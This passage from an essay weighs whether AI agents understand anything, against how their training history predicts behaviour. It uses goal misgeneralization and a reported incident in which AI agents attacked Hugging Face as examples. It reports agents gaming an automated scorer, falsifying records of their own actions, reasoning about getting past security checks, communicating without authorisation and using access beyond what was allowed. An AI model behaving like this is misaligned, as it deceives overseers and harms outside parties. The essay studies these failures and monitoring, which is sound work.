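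The structuring cause is less clearly a fact about meaning. A series of rewards changed the agent's weights, and we can describe those rewards without saying what any of the agent's states represent. Dretske would say that a state gets its meaning from the same process that gave it its effects. He may be right, but someone who doubts that the agent means anything can still accept the whole causal explanation.

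### When history is evidence

In practice we never know everything that matters about a model's state. Developers can read every weight, but they can't work out from the weights what the model would do in every situation. Knowing how it was trained can give them good evidence of what it would do.

Suppose that some models give up when a task looks impossible, while others persist and will try anything. On an impossible task, the persistent ones break the rules half the time and the others only 1 per cent of the time. Suppose also that training which rewards cheating produces a persistent model in 60 per cent of cases, while training which penalises cheating does so in 10 per cent. If s is the kind of model, then

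P(breaks rules | history) = Σₛ P(breaks rules | s) × P(s | history)

For a model whose training rewarded cheating, the probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.30. For a model whose training penalised cheating, it is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.06. So the training history makes a large difference to what we should expect. But if tests show that the model is persistent, the probability is 0.5 regardless of its training.

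A simple experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, shows how this works in real networks. An agent moves around a grid, gaining a point for each apple it collects and losing a point whenever a monster attacks it. It can also pick up shields. When a monster attacks an agent with a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields are useless once all the monsters are gone.

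The researchers rewarded all the agents for the same things, but trained some on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were usually still around, and others on games of 100 or 200 steps. They then tested the agents on games of 200 steps, averaging the results over 100 games. The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields even when no monsters were left. Those trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200, and mostly collected apples once the monsters were gone.

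Someone who watched only the start of a game might not have been able to tell these agents apart, but the length of their training games would have suggested what to expect at step 150. History is therefore useful for prediction here, though not quite in the way teleosemantics uses it. Training presumably favoured picking up shields because shields prevented attacks. That function alone would lead us to expect the agents to stop when there were no attacks left to prevent. To predict what they did, we have to know that they had little experience of a world without monsters. The frog snaps at pellets for a similar reason.

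OpenAI found some evidence of this kind after the Hugging Face incident. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, the agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools in order to cheat. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says may have made the model more likely to behave similarly in the July test. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more common during training. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since OpenAI didn't compare the model with an otherwise identical one that lacked the reinforcement. But the reinforcement would have been a good reason to expect trouble beforehand, just as training on raters' approval is a reason to expect flattery.

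METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to investigate serious incidents by asking what "motives" led to them and how training and deployment produced those motives. Developers could answer the second question without settling whether the motives were real in Searle's sense.

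If an engineer finds that a random file matches the weights of a model that learned to cheat, she should expect this chance-made model to cheat too. The trained model's history is evidence about the chance-made model, even though the chance-made model doesn't share that history. So a history can be very informative about what a system will do even if the system doesn't need to have that history.

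### Too ungrounded to be dangerous?

Tom might have a different reason not to worry. If a language model has no real connection to the world, it should make mistakes when it has to act in it, and a system that can't carry out an attack isn't much of a threat.

This claim, unlike Searle's, is relevant to risk, and we can test it without deciding whether the model understands anything. Bender and Koller made a prediction of this kind about the octopus, and it failed for later chatbots. It also did badly in July, when the agents found previously unknown weaknesses, divided up the work and shared what they learned with others.

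Computers are an unusually easy environment for a language model because it can send commands and receive results as text, so the agents' success is weak evidence about whether they could build a coconut catapult. It does show that an agent can do serious damage without a body, and much of what people care about is now on computers.

Some sceptics about content don't expect models to be incompetent. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, for example, holds that a system can deal competently with the world without having states about it. If so, denying that a model has such states gives us no reason to expect its attacks to fail.

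Millière and Buckner point out that a model may do well on a test because it has seen similar questions, and fail when the wording changes slightly. But testers also have to be careful about what a failure shows, because a model may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. An agent that fails to break into a computer today might succeed with more time, better tools or help from other agents. METR thinks the agents in July together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it ran for a very long time.

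An agent that misunderstands its situation may be less able to carry out a complicated attack but more likely to cause an accident. The agents were wrong about the scorer, which was a large part of why they kept going. In another case, an agent told the others it would go ahead with a plan unless someone objected, then gave them about 40 seconds to do so.

Giving a model a better connection to the world can also increase the risk of harm. After the incident, OpenAI restricted its agents' internet access and put them in more isolated environments. A critic may say that a model needs connections to the world before its words can mean anything, but those connections also allowed the agents to do harm. A developer has good reason to keep track of them, whether or not they count as grounding.

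### "Deceive" and "scheme"

People who study harmful behaviour in AI systems often use words such as "deceive" and "scheme". Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warn against this in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They define scheming as pursuing the wrong goals covertly and strategically, and compare research on it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. They think the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in the animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and had no clear theory of what they were testing. Nim, a chimpanzee who was one of the best-known of these apes, seemed to make sentences in sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of Nim and found that he was often copying signs his teachers had just made.

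This mistake is easy to make with the Hugging Face agents because some of their remarks are memorable. Some agents wrote about sacrificing themselves for the "collective", and one that found the message board wrote, "OH MY GOD!" Agents that learned from human writing could produce such remarks without feeling anything, and a few quotations from over a thousand long transcripts don't show what most agents were doing.

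Counting cases is better than collecting anecdotes, but it doesn't remove the problem. METR found that at least 20 per cent of the agents in its dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Earlier estimates were about 50 per cent, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other kinds of tampering with the scorer. METR relied on an AI model to read most of the transcripts, so the figures partly depend on what the researchers asked for and how well the model understood, or at least followed, the request.

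Other researchers define deception with fewer assumptions about the mind. In a 2024 survey of AI deception, Peter Park and colleagues count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes people to have false beliefs as a way of achieving some outcome other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without being conscious or having beliefs. If a chatbot regularly misleads customers because this increases sales, it deceives them, and they have the same reason to want it stopped whatever is going on inside it.

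This definition works well for harm that has already happened, but less well for failed attempts. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent had falsified a record of what it did. The examples METR saw were small and obvious tests. The agents were developing these methods to fool the automatic scorer, but it never checked the records. Nobody ended up with a false belief as a result, so by its effects alone the plan wasn't deception. Yet a developer would want to know about it, because the next scorer might check the records. To count it as deception, we have to say what the agents' behaviour was directed at, which brings back some of the vocabulary the definition was supposed to avoid.

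The words we use to describe the agents also affect what we expect them to do next. If we say that they tried to deceive an automatic scorer, we should expect them to hide cheating from other automatic checks, and METR found that they often reasoned about getting past security checks too. If we say that they were scheming against people, we should also expect them to hide things from OpenAI staff, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Greenblatt says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that one of the most severe cases was a harmful code change with a misleading description. So Summerfield and colleagues are right that a word like "scheming" can suggest more than the evidence supports. But saying "it only predicts tokens" gives us no reason to expect any of this behaviour.

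A better way to settle some of these questions would be to look inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal state to count as something like a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it doesn't, for example, mark both a sentence and its negation as true.
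- Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing its output.

They deliberately leave aside reference, grounding and the intention to communicate. If a model had such a state, and the state marked a sentence as false while the model asserted that sentence to get a reward, we would have good evidence of deception in a sense that matters for safety. Tom could still say that the state wasn't a real belief. METR didn't measure this, and mostly had to go by what the agents wrote.

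### Blame, law and trust

Whether the agents understood matters more when we ask who is to blame. We usually blame people for harm if they knew what they were doing, or should have known. Several agents wrote that the attack was unethical and then carried on. If a person had written this and meant it, she would be more to blame, because it would show she knew the attack was wrong. If the words meant nothing to the agents, they show only that the agents had learned to produce such sentences. Searle's question about whether a machine's motivation is real makes sense here, although it was little help in judging the danger.

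Content alone wouldn't be enough for blame either. A frog may represent flies, but nobody blames it for eating them. To be blameworthy, an agent would at least have to understand what it was doing to others and be able to act on that understanding. Saying that an agent meets these conditions is a much stronger claim than saying that some of its states are about Hugging Face.

We can blame people without settling whether the agents understood Hugging Face. OpenAI says that one of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, but that the people handling a related security problem in July didn't realise its significance. It also says that its system for monitoring agents' reasoning wasn't running on these tests, and that the current version of that system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. Whether this was careless depends on what the staff knew and could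 reasonably have done.

The law makes a similar distinction. Negligence usually depends on whether someone took reasonable care to prevent harm they could have foreseen. Serious crimes like fraud usually require a state of mind, such as an intention to deceive. Suppose an agent tricks a customer into paying for something worthless, and nobody at the company intended or expected this. If the agent can't have intentions, perhaps nobody committed fraud, although the customer has lost just as much money. Legislators could make companies responsible for what their agents do, without first deciding whether an agent can intend to deceive.

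Understanding also matters for some kinds of trust. When a friend tells Mara that her coconut is bad, Mara may rely on the friend's record of being right about coconuts, but she may also rely on the friend to care whether the claim is true and to take responsibility if it isn't. She can trust a chatbot on its record, as she trusts a thermometer, if its answers have been reliable. It is much less clear that she can trust it to care about the truth and take responsibility if it doesn't understand what it is telling her.

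For many purposes the first kind of trust is enough. Monitoring an agent's written reasoning works only if that reasoning is a good guide to what the agent will do, and developers can check this by comparing the two. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews people for jobs and explains its recommendations. If the model prefers candidates of one race but gives other reasons, its explanations are useless to an employer who wants to know why it rejected someone, whether or not the model understands them.
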